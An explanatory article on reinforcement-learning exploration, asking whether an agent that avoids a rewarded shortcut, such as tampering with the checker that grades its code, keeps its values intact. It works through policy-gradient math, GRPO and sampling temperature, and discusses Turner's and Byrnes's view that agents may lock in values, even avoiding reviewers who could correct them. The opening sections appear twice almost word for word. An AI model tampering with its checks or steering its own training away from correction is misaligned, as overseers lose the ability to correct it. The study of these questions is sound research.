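# Exploration in reinforcement learning and an agent's avoidance of experiences that would change its values

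## How avoiding an experience can protect an agent's values

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that came before high reward more likely. Game-playing programs and walking robots learn this way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also do so late in their training.

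In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed set of examples, the agent's own choices largely determine which examples it learns from. An agent that never enters a certain kind of situation collects no reward there, so the reward there cannot change it. Engineers usually consider this a defect, because the agent may miss something better than what it already does. They have devised many methods, called exploration, to push it into actions that it would rarely choose. Some writers on AI safety have noticed that the defect could also be useful. If the rewards are flawed and reinforce bad behavior in some situations, an agent that already behaves well may continue to do so if it stays out of those situations.

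### Policies, rewards and updates

An agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the policy is a neural network, the last layer produces a score for each available action, called a logit. An action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

Suppose that a coding agent comes, again and again, to a fork. It can do the task as its designers intended, for a reward of 1. Or it can take a shortcut and tamper with the program that checks its work, for a reward of 2. The designers do not want the tampering, but their checker pays for it all the same. (The usual name for earning high reward in a way that the designers did not intend is reward hacking.) Early training has made the shortcut very unlikely: the logit of the intended path stands well above that of the shortcut. The difference between them, the logit gap *G*, fixes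 the probability *p* of the shortcut:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^*G*), which is about e^(−*G*) when *G* is large.

The simplest algorithm for changing such a policy is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It lets the agent act, adds up the reward *R* that followed, and shifts the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, the gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the effect as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering it for actions that lead to low ones. In the chess example of *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward is 1 for a win, −1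 for a loss and 0 for anything else, so moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games become less probable.

The formula contains only the action that the agent took. Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that it learns from what the current policy does. Off-policy methods, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines them, follow one policy while learning the value of another, so they can learn from experience that the policy being trained would never have produced. Language models go through both kinds of training. In the standard sequence that *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes, a model first learns to predict text from a static, external collection, and only afterwards learns by reinforcement from text that it generates itself. In that last stage, the model writes answers, a scoring model rates them, and the algorithm updates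 the model on its recent samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this loop in detail.

Suppose training can adjust only *G*, and α is 0.1. If the agent takes the shortcut at the fork, the update lowers *G* by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − *p*), or almost exactly 0.2. If it takes the intended path, the update raises *G* by 0.1 × 1 × *p*, a tiny amount, because the policy already chooses that path nearly every time. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an average change per visit of −α · *p* · (1 − *p*) · (2 − 1). This average change always favors the shortcut, which has the higher reward, but it shrinks as *p* approaches 0.

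An exposure is one training sample in which the agent takes the avoided action and receives the reward for it. The table shows how rare exposures become as the gap widens.

| Logit gap *G* | The agent takes the shortcut once in | Chance of any exposure in 10,000 visits | Visits until the average update makes both actions equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 149 visits | near certain | about 1,600 |
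| 10 | 22,000 visits | about 36% | about 220,000 |
| 15 | 3.3 million visits | about 0.3% | about 33 million |

A gap of 5 gives very little protection. A gap of 15 will last longer than many training runs, though in theory it still only delays the change. Ordinary success also restores part of the gap. At a gap of 10, one exposure reduces it by 0.2, and the roughly 22,000 honest visits before the next exposure add back about 0.1. The example overstates the protection in one way, because a real network does not have separate parameters for each fork. Reward for a small cheat elsewhere might narrow the gap without any exposure at this fork.

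From an engineer's point of view, this is a training failure, because the agent keeps getting a reward of 1 when it could get 2. According to *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), training on expected reward alone is prone to getting trapped in a local optimum, and Williams and Peng added an entropy term to REINFORCE in 1991 to combat this.

### The argument for protection

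The safety argument concerns an agent's values, not only the low probability of an experience. Values here are the learned motives that steer the agent's choices, and using the term does not imply that the agent has feelings. Value drift occurs when reinforcement substantially changes which motives steer the agent's everyday decisions. In value-guided avoidance, an agent's existing values tend to keep it out of situations where reinforcement would change them.

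The argument depends on three assumptions. First, training reinforces only behaviour that occurs. Second, early training, in places where the shortcut was missing or out of reach, has given the agent a motive to do the task as intended. Third, the agent can foresee what reward at the fork would do to that motive, or has at least learned to avoid the shortcut. If all three hold, the agent does not take the shortcut, so training never reinforces it and the motive survives, even though the reward function would have favoured tampering.

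The REINFORCE formula implies that training reinforces only what occurs, apart from the two exceptions already noted, off-policy data and reward elsewhere that generalises. The claim about where the intended motive comes from is more contentious. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, defended it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues against the common assumption that a capable agent will end up pursuing the reward number for its own sake. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it and does not give the agent a goal. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish in a bin, the network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens the handling of rubbish. The button played no part in the robot's decision, so the update gives the robot no particular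 reason to seek the button.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, was more cautious in the comments under Turner's essay. He wrote that if reward and task completion occur together in the first examples, the agent might come to want task completion, or reward, or both in some proportion, and that predicting which is "a bit fraught". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that incomplete exploration could make an agent want to complete the task instead of wanting reward unless the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden found the story plausible where reward and task nearly always agree and differ only in a few extreme situations. He found it much less plausible where small deviations are everywhere, as when human raters score a model's answers and the model can almost always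 do slightly better by working out what will please the rater. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but replied that details of the training algorithm, such as a penalty on complexity, can favour one motive even when another earns slightly more reward.

Finnveden's distinction seems to me the right one to use: an agent can protect its values by avoiding an experience only if it has an option that avoids it. An agent can stay out of the states where a tampering shortcut is available, but it can't avoid being rewarded for flattery in this way if a little flattery earns more reward on every answer.

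## How avoiding an experience can protect an agent's values

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that came before high reward more probable. Game-playing programs and walking robots learn this way, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, late in their training.

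In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on a fixed set of examples, the agent's own choices largely determine which examples the algorithm learns from. An agent that never enters a certain kind of situation collects no reward there, so the reward there cannot change it. Engineers usually consider this a defect, because the agent may miss something better than what it already does, and they have devised many methods, called exploration, to push it into actions it would rarely choose. Some writers on AI safety have noticed that the defect could also be useful. If some situations reward bad behavior, an agent that already behaves well and avoids those situations may continue to behave well.

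### Policies, rewards and updates

An agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a neural network, the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each available action. A standard formula then makes each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

Suppose that a coding agent comes, again and again, to a fork. It can do the task as its designers intended, for a reward of 1. Or it can take a shortcut and tamper with the program that checks its work, for a reward of 2. The designers do not want the tampering, but their checker pays for it all the same. (The usual name for earning high reward in a way that the designers did not intend is reward hacking.) Early training has made the shortcut very unlikely: the logit of the intended path stands well above that of the shortcut. The difference between them, the logit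 gap *G*, fixes the probability *p* of the shortcut:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^*G*), which is about e^(−*G*) when *G* is large.

The simplest algorithm for changing such a policy is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It lets the agent act, adds up the reward *R* that followed, and shifts the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, the gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the update as raising the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns and lowering that of actions that lead to low returns. In the chess example in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a win earns 1,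 a loss −1 and anything else 0, so moves made in won games become more probable and moves made in lost games become less probable.

The formula contains only the action that the agent took. This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the agent learns from what its current policy does. Off-policy methods, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines them, follow one policy while learning the value of another, so they can learn from experience that the policy in training would never have produced. Language models go through both kinds of training. In the standard sequence that *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes, a model first learns to predict text from a static, external collection, and only then learns by reinforcement from text that it generates itself. In that last stage, a scoring model rates the model's answers, and the algorithm updates the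 model on its own recent samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this loop in detail.

Suppose training can adjust only *G*, and α is 0.1. If the agent takes the shortcut at the fork, the update lowers *G* by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − *p*), or almost exactly 0.2. If the agent takes the intended path, the update raises *G* by 0.1 × 1 × *p*, a tiny amount, because the policy already chooses that path nearly every time. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an average change per visit of −α · *p* · (1 − *p*) · (2 − 1). The average change always favors the shortcut, because the shortcut gives more reward, but it shrinks along with *p*.

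An exposure is one training sample in which the agent takes the avoided action and collects the reward for it. Exposures become scarce quickly as the gap widens:

| Logit gap *G* | The agent takes the shortcut once in | Chance of any exposure in 10,000 visits | Visits until the average update makes both actions equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 149 visits | near certain | about 1,600 |
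| 10 | 22,000 visits | about 36% | about 220,000 |
| 15 | 3.3 million visits | about 0.3% | about 33 million |

A gap of 5 gives very little protection. A gap of 15 will last through many training runs, though in theory it still only delays the change. Ordinary success also repairs some of the damage. At a gap of 10, one exposure narrows the gap by 0.2, and the roughly 22,000 honest visits before the next exposure widen it by about 0.1. The example overstates the protection in one way, because a real network has no separate parameter for each fork. Reward for a small cheat elsewhere might narrow the gap at this fork without any exposure.

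For the engineer, this is a training failure, because the agent keeps getting a reward of 1 when it could get 2. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) notes that training on expected reward alone tends to get stuck in such local optima. Williams and Peng added an entropy term to REINFORCE in 1991 to counter this.

### The argument for protection

In this safety argument, an agent's values are the learned motives that steer its choices, whether or not it has feelings. Value drift occurs when reinforcement substantially changes which motives steer the agent's everyday decisions. In value-guided avoidance, an agent's current values tend to keep it out of situations where reinforcement would change them.

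The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that training reinforces only behaviour that occurs. The second is that early training, in environments where the shortcut was missing or out of reach, gave the agent a motive to do the task as intended. The third is that the agent can foresee what reward at the fork would do to that motive, or has at least learned to avoid the shortcut. If all three hold, the agent does not take the shortcut, so training never reinforces it and the motive survives, even though the reward function would have favoured tampering all along.

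The REINFORCE formula implies that training reinforces only what occurs, with exceptions for off-policy data and for reward elsewhere that generalises. The claim about where the intended motive comes from is more contentious. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, defended it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which disputes the common assumption that a capable agent will end up pursuing the reward number for its own sake. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than giving the agent a goal. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish in a bin, the network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens its handling of rubbish. The button played no part in the robot's decision, so the update gives the robot no particular reason to seek the button.

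Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, was more cautious in the comments under Turner's essay. If reward and task completion go together in the first examples, he wrote, the agent might come to want task completion, reward, or a mix of both, and it is hard to predict which. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that incomplete exploration could make an agent want to complete the task instead of wanting reward unless the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden thought incomplete exploration could plausibly have this effect where reward and task nearly always agree and differ only in a few extreme situations. He found it much less plausible where small deviations are everywhere, as when human raters score a model's answers and the model can almost always do slightly better by working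 out what will please the rater. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but replied that details of the training algorithm can favour one motive even when another earns slightly more reward.

If Finnveden is right, an agent can avoid an experience only if a distinct action leads to it. Tampering with a checker is such an action, but when a little flattery is rewarded in every answer, the agent has no separate action to avoid.

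In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training knows nothing of reward, so updates have no reward-seeking computation to strengthen. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025) withdraws this argument for language models, which have already read about reward during pretraining. Reinforcement may therefore strengthen their reward-focused reasoning from the first step. When the shortcut is unavailable, "do the task" and "do whatever scores" lead to the same action, and success strengthens whichever motive produced it. Only an agent motivated to do the task will later avoid the shortcut. Avoidance cannot help at this stage, because the model does not choose its pretraining text. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce an agent that pursues the reward signal as such. A commenter on the 2025 post wrote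 that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim at solving the task, but that "the task" in this sense is closer to the reward than to what people intended, and tampering with test code can count as solving it. An agent with that motive has no reason to avoid the shortcut.

Turner illustrates the remaining premise, foresight, with a drug. Certain theorems guarantee that a learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward, provided that it keeps trying everything. If an enormously rewarding drug were on the far side of the world, a learner that met the theorems' conditions would end up crossing the world to take it. Turner argues that real learners need not do this, because nothing forces them to try the drug, and that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Similarly, once the rubbish robot can predict that pressing its own button would train it to press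 the button, it can also predict that it would stop clearing rubbish, so its present motive gives it a reason not to press.

If the robot hit the button by accident while exploring early on, the update would make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a child who doesn't yet understand addiction. So foresight protects the agent only once it can predict these effects. Until then, the designers have to keep it away from the button, and many training schedules explore most during this phase.

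Byrnes made the same argument with more attention to exploration. An agent that wants the task done and is smart, self-aware and in control of its situation may deliberately avoid cases where reward diverges from the task, because entering them would end its concern for the task. Byrnes compared this to his own avoidance of highly addictive drugs. He called the result "deliberately-imperfect exploration" and thought that designers would allow for it anyway, since perfect exploration would have the agent drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. An agent with enough foresight to avoid that can also avoid experiences that would change its values.

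He did not offer this as a safety proposal. He was glad that agents might never wirehead (seize control of their own reward). But he was very unhappy that agents might lock in their values before those values are exactly what the programmers want, and he put this behaviour in roughly the same category as gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. The mechanism can protect a bad motive as well as a good one. If early training had left the coding agent with a motive to write code that merely looks finished, the agent would use the same foresight to avoid the reviewers who could correct it.

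A commenter on Turner's 2025 post questioned the drug comparison, suspecting that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward. On that reading, the example shows competent reward-seeking, and a similar agent would take the shortcut at the fork, where tampering yields more reward. A reader of the 2022 essay asked about an agent that likes raspberries but expects reward for blueberries. It might avoid blueberries to keep its taste from changing, or collect them on purpose so that training has nothing to correct. Byrnes answered that this depends on what the update acts on. An agent preserves its values by scoring well if training selects among whole policies, as evolution selects among genomes, but by avoiding the experience if training adjusts particular motives within one lifetime. Policy-gradient training has something of both, since the update may come only after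 the episode ends, yet it strengthens the particular computations that produced the action.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the protective argument into an algorithm. The algorithm modifies an off-policy learner, which learns from stored experiences. When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the prediction of the agent's reward model, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and stores the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. In one test, an agent earns reward by moving a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points while the agent's presses there push the box down. The ordinary learner exploited the cell,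 while the modified learner rejected the experiences with the spurious reward. Across four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks, with ten runs each, the modified learner performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

These results are evidence about whether the premises are sufficient, but much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training meets them. Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a starting set of experiences free of hacking, which in the gridworlds came from practising in a version with the hack removed. In a task where a bucket over the agent's head made every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the agent could also forecast with an accurate model of the world. Unlike Turner's agent, theirs has the dangerous experience and chooses not to learn from it, so a random exploratory step into the shortcut does no harm by itself.

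### What carries the avoidance

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the field's methods into policy-based, value-based and model-based ones. An agent's avoidance of an action can come from any of the corresponding parts: a habit in its policy, a low estimate of the action's value in its value function, or a plan that uses its model to look ahead. In each case the agent takes the intended path thousands of times in a row, so the three look alike from outside, but exploration affects them differently.

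A habit of avoiding the shortcut is just a low logit for taking it, and the agent need not represent any reason for the habit. Anything that changes how the algorithm samples actions therefore affects the habit directly. For example, a sampling temperature of 2 halves the logits, which reduces a logit gap of 10 to 5 and makes exposures roughly 150 times as frequent. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy during training for spreading its probability over many actions, narrows the gap even if the agent never takes the shortcut. A novelty bonus, which is extra reward for rarely visited situations, does little to a pure habit at first, because the agent collects the bonus only after it has reached such a situation.

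A value estimate is the agent's learned forecast of the reward that will follow an action. Suppose the estimate is 1 for the intended path and, wrongly, 0 for the shortcut, and the agent picks whichever is higher. The error persists because the agent can correct it only by taking the shortcut, which it never does. If each exposure closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true reward of 2, the shortcut's estimate is 0.94 after six exposures, and the agent still prefers the intended path. After the seventh it is 1.04, and the agent switches. An agent that picks at random between the two paths on 1% of visits would get seven exposures in about 1,400 visits, however low the original estimate was. A novelty bonus can cause the switch sooner if the algorithm adds it to the estimates of untried actions, because the shortcut's total may then exceed the intended path's before anyone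 has learned the shortcut's reward.

Planning is avoidance in Turner's and Byrnes's full sense, because the agent predicts where an action leads, including how reinforcement would change the agent itself, and judges the outcome by its present values. Jacob Cannell objected to Turner that an agent able to predict the update would also predict the higher reward and pursue it. Random noise disrupts a plan less than a habit if the shortcut takes several steps, because a planning agent can turn back after the first wrong step and can choose routes where a slip is harmless. An entropy bonus, however, penalises near-certainty in the policy whatever the reason for it, so it works against both plans and habits.

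An agent's plans may survive even an exposure to such an experience. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, the forum user peligrietzer imagines someone who cares about mathematics and takes ketamine before an evening's study without knowing its effects. The evening is pleasant, but the studying goes terribly. Reinforcement makes the person more likely to take the drug before studying again, but they have also learned that it harms their studying, and their older, stronger motive to do mathematics now leads them to avoid it. Because reinforcement is gradual, a single exposure creates only a weak new motive, and the knowledge gained may influence the person more. Peligrietzer proposed testing this by rewarding an agent for jumping high, then offering it green potions that weaken its jump but multiply its reward by enough to make them worth taking. He guessed, with low confidence, that the agent would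 try the potions and then avoid them, though he allowed that the outcome might depend on whether the reinforcement or the new knowledge took effect faster. When someone later asked about the experiment, he had not yet run it.

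## Random noise and sampling temperature

An agent keeps avoiding an action only while rewarded instances of that action stay out of its training data. How long this lasts depends on how often the agent takes the action by chance and how much one such sample changes its policy. In a simple agent, the logit gap determines how often the agent takes the action, and the learning rate and the difference in reward determine how much the policy changes. Random actions and higher sampling temperatures make the agent take the action more often, and some training algorithms also alter how much each sample changes the policy.

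### How a rare action comes to be reinforced

At the coding agent's fork the intended path pays 1 and the shortcut pays 2. Call the difference in reward *D*, and this time give each action its own logit. Suppose that the algorithm can compute the exact gradient, which averages the update over everything the policy might do, whether or not the agent does it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write one step of this algorithm as

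θ(*a*) ← θ(*a*) + η · π(*a*) · (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*).

Here θ(*a*) is the logit of action *a*, *r*(*a*) is its reward, *r̄* is the policy's average reward and η is the learning rate (α in the opening example). If the agent takes the shortcut with probability *p*, the average reward is 1 + *pD*. The shortcut pays (1 − *p*)*D* more than that, so its logit rises by η · *p* · (1 − *p*) · *D*. The intended path pays *pD* less than the average, and its logit falls by the same amount. Each visit therefore narrows the gap by

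2η · *D* · *p* · (1 − *p*), or about 2η · *D* · e^(−*G*) when *G* is large.

Adding up the time spent at every width from *G* down to 0 gives a closing time of about

e^*G* / (2η*D*).

The exact sum is (e^*G* − e^(−*G*) + 2*G*) / (2η*D*). With *D* = 1, a gap of 10 takes about 11,000/η visits to close and a gap of 5 takes about 79/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, those are about 110,000 and 790 visits. The opening example needed twice as long for a gap of 10 because training adjusted only the gap itself, whereas here it moves both logits. For a starting gap of 10, narrowing it to 9 takes 63% of the visits, and narrowing it to 5 takes over 99%.

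Real algorithms, such as REINFORCE, do not have the exact gradient and learn only from the actions the agent took. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses a version in which taking action *a* for a reward *R* raises its logit by η · (1 − π(*a*)) · *R* and lowers the logit of every other action *b* by η · π(*b*) · *R*. Most systems first subtract a baseline, such as the policy's average reward, from *R*, so that an action gains only if it did better than usual. On the rare occasions when the agent takes the shortcut, the reward exceeds the baseline by about *D*, so the shortcut's logit rises by about η*D*, the intended path's falls by about η*D*, and the gap between them shrinks by about 2η*D*. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and *D* = 1, each exposure shrinks the gap by about 0.2, so closing a gap of 10 takes about 50 exposures.

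Each exposure multiplies the odds that the agent takes the shortcut by about 1.2, so exposures become more frequent. The first takes 22,000 visits on average, and the second takes 18,000 more. The first ten of the fifty exposures take about 105,000 visits, and the other forty take only about 16,000. If exposures followed this average timetable, an engineer who checked the agent every 10,000 visits would still find it taking the shortcut in fewer than 1% of visits at the twelfth check, but would find its preference completely reversed at the thirteenth.

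Raising the learning rate from η = 1 to η = 5 reduces the number of exposures needed from five to one, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first exposure. The agent still has to find the shortcut by chance, which takes 22,000 visits on average. The formula for the exact gradient does not show this limit, because it divides the whole closing time by η.

The baseline also removes the repair seen in the opening example, where ordinary success restored about half of what each exposure took away. An honest visit now earns almost exactly what the baseline predicts, so it barely changes the gap.

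Language model training often uses a stricter baseline. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight at the fork, with one shortcut and seven honest answers, the shortcut scores about +2.6 and the honest answers about −0.4. The scores would be the same if the shortcut's reward were 1.01 instead of 2, because the division cancels *D*. GRPO can therefore reinforce a shortcut with a slightly higher reward as strongly as one with double the reward. If all eight answers are honest, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them.

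GRPO also slows the change by clipping its updates. Once a round of training has raised an action's probability by a set proportion, the algorithm stops raising it in that round. With a common limit of 20%, closing a gap of 10 takes roughly 55 rounds that each contain an exposure, however high the learning rate.

### What the theory treats as a defect

Researchers on policy gradients know this slowness well and treat it as a problem to fix. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) call a policy "sub-optimally saturated" when it has concentrated its probability on inferior actions. They attribute this to a bad starting point or to a sudden change in the environment after the policy has settled. Their estimator uses noise in the reward and errors in the agent's value estimates to escape saturation. The coding agent is a clear example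 of the second cause, since it settled on the intended path while the shortcut was out of reach. Its policy is saturated on the wrong action according to the reward function, but that saturation keeps the agent on the path its designers intended, and any method that cures it also removes this protection.

A small early lead can produce this state. Mei and colleagues trained a policy with the exact gradient on three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, using a learning rate of 0.4. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the best action within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities exchanged, it took more than 7,000 steps. The action that pays 0.9 then starts out five times as probable as the best one, so its logit at first grows more than four times as fast. The policy settles on it, and the best action catches up slowly because it pays only 0.1 more.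 An agent that learns early to do the task honestly, for nearly as much reward as cheating would bring, is in a similar position.

Failures at the task can widen the gap further. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Actions worse than the usual one pull the average reward down, so the usual action beats the average and its logit grows at nearly full speed. Suppose the coding agent also fails the task on 5% of visits, for a reward of 0. The intended path now beats the average by 0.05, and its logit grows about a thousand times as fast as the shortcut's. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exact gradient cuts the failures to 0.5% in about 900 visits. By then the shortcut is about a third as likely as before, so getting better at the task makes the agent avoid the shortcut more for a while, although it has learned nothing about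 it.

Mei and Osband's remedy multiplies each term of the update by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how much better than average the action is, times how improbable it was. In the limiting case, it deletes every term from a worse-than-average action. They prove a bound on the escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the dominant action's probability and the best action's. But the bound also divides by the total probability of all actions except the dominant one. At a fork with two paths, that total is *p*, so the bound still grows roughly as e^*G*. The method removes the extra delay that failures cause, but the basic wait still provides protection. The guarantee assumes a separate logit for every action in every situation, and they give a counterexample for networks that share parameters. In a test with a shared network on images of handwritten digits,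 however, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard one.

Delays can compound over several steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states with at most three actions in each. The algorithm has exact gradients and starts with every action equally likely. Up to constants, the learning time for a state is at least the learning time two links earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six links further on take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so it shows how slow learning can get but is little guide to typical tasks. More sampling would not have helped, because the algorithm already had exact gradients. A shortcut that is rewarded only after a series of well-chosen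 steps may stay unlearned even after many exposures.

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness in general to the best action having a probability close to zero. None of this makes an avoidance permanent. *Small steps no more* proves that the sampled softmax update reaches the best action with probability 1, at any constant learning rate, in a problem with one decision, finitely many actions and no ties in average reward. The core of the proof is to assume that the agent takes only one action from some point on and derive a contradiction. Each update raises that action's logit in proportion to the probability of doing something else, and if the other actions occur only finitely often, those probabilities add up to a finite total. All the logits therefore stay finite, so every action keeps some minimum probability.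 Over infinitely many steps the agent would then take every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

The natural gradient, which rescales each step to compensate for small probabilities, escapes quickly when it has exact gradients. Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO, a widely used related algorithm. But when the natural gradient learns from the agent's own samples at a constant learning rate, it can commit so fast that, with some probability, the agent takes a single action forever. This is the only case here in which the avoidance never wears off. Which action the agent keeps depends on chance in the first few samples, so it can just as well be a bad one.

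### Random actions

Epsilon-greedy is the oldest way to force exploration. On most steps the agent takes the action it rates highest, and with a small probability ε it picks one at random. The random choice ignores how strongly the agent disfavours an action. At a fork with two paths and ε = 0.1, an agent that rates the shortcut lower still takes it on 5% of visits, whether the ratings differ by 5 or 50.

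Random noise rarely produces a long chain of unusual actions. Suppose tampering takes five particular steps in a row, each one a departure from what the agent would normally do, and ten actions are available at every step. The random rule picks each required action with probability 0.1/10, or 0.01, so it picks all five with probability 0.01^5, which is 10^−10, or once in ten billion attempts. After a single random step, the agent goes back to following its own preferences, which lead it back to the task. Noise on a robot's motor commands has the same weakness, since independent jolts tend to cancel out and seldom add up to a different way of moving.

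The protection depends on how many of the five steps the agent avoids. If it avoids only the first, such as opening the file that holds the tests, and would carry on with the other four from habit, a single slip can lead to tampering. The probability is then about 0.01 × 0.91^4, or 0.7%, some 70 million times higher than if it avoided all five. A motive that opposes tampering at every stage therefore protects against random noise far better than a reluctance to begin.

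Language models may be close to the case with one guarded step, because pretraining teaches them to continue whatever text comes before, including their own slips. However, in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that randomness in word choice tends to produce many variations on one high-level strategy, and that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that only varies the wording of its honest approach gets no exposure to the experiences it avoids.

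### Sampling temperature

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from the probabilities that its logits define. Dividing the logits by a temperature *T* changes a gap of *G* between two logits to *G*/*T*. Unlike epsilon-greedy, temperature sampling preserves the policy's ranking of tokens, so a strongly disfavoured token stays less likely than a mildly disfavoured one at any temperature.

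For a gap of 10, the shortcut's probability is 0.000045 at a temperature of 1, about 0.0013 at 1.5 and about 0.0067 at 2. In 10,000 samples, the agent would take the shortcut on average about 0.45, 13 and 67 times, respectively.

That counts only how often the agent turns onto the shortcut. To earn the reward it must also carry the tampering through, and heat makes mistakes more common everywhere else too. Suppose the agent has to write 100 more tokens without a slip, and the chance of a slip at each token is 1% at a temperature of 1. In the last column are the samples, out of 10,000, in which the agent takes the shortcut and completes it:

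| Temperature | Effective gap | Shortcuts begun in 10,000 samples | Shortcuts begun and completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 67 | 0.005 |

Exposures peak at a temperature a little above 1 and then fall sharply, because at very high temperatures the agent makes too many slips to complete the cheat. The assumption that any slip ruins the attempt is strict, since most alternative words do no harm. If the task tolerated more slips, the peak would be at a higher temperature. Slips rarely spoil a shortcut that takes only a few words, such as one command that deletes a failing test, so the third column is a better guide for those cases.

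### Correcting for the temperature

The effect of an exposure on the gap depends on how the algorithm accounts for sampling temperature. If it samples at one temperature and updates the policy as defined at another, it is learning off-policy. Training code handles this mismatch in several ways, and for a protected action the choice of method matters as much as the temperature.

Zhou and colleagues compute each token's probability at the temperature at which the model sampled it, so they train the same policy they sample from. Compared with a temperature of 1, each exposure at a temperature of 2 reduces the underlying gap by half as much, because the temperature also divides the logits in the gradient. But exposures are about 147 times as frequent, so at a learning rate of 0.1, a gap of 10 closes in about 3,200 visits instead of 110,000.

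An algorithm can also ignore the mismatch and update as if it had sampled at a temperature of 1. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let It Calm* that this implicitly multiplies each response's influence by the ratio of its probability under the sampler to its probability under the policy. For the shortcut at a temperature of 2, the ratio is 147. All 67 exposures count in full, and the gap closes even sooner. Such updates can also make training unstable, as Yang and colleagues found with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

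The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's update by the sample's probability at a temperature of 1 divided by its probability at the sampling temperature. An exposure at a temperature of 2 then reduces the gap by 0.2/147. Over 10,000 samples, the 67 exposures reduce it by about 0.09 in total, the same as 0.45 full-strength exposures at a temperature of 1. On average, a gap of 10 therefore lasts about as long as it would have at a temperature of 1, but the result varies less between runs. At a temperature of 1, about 64% of runs of 10,000 samples contain no exposure and leave the gap intact. At a temperature of 2 with the correction, almost every run reduces it slightly.

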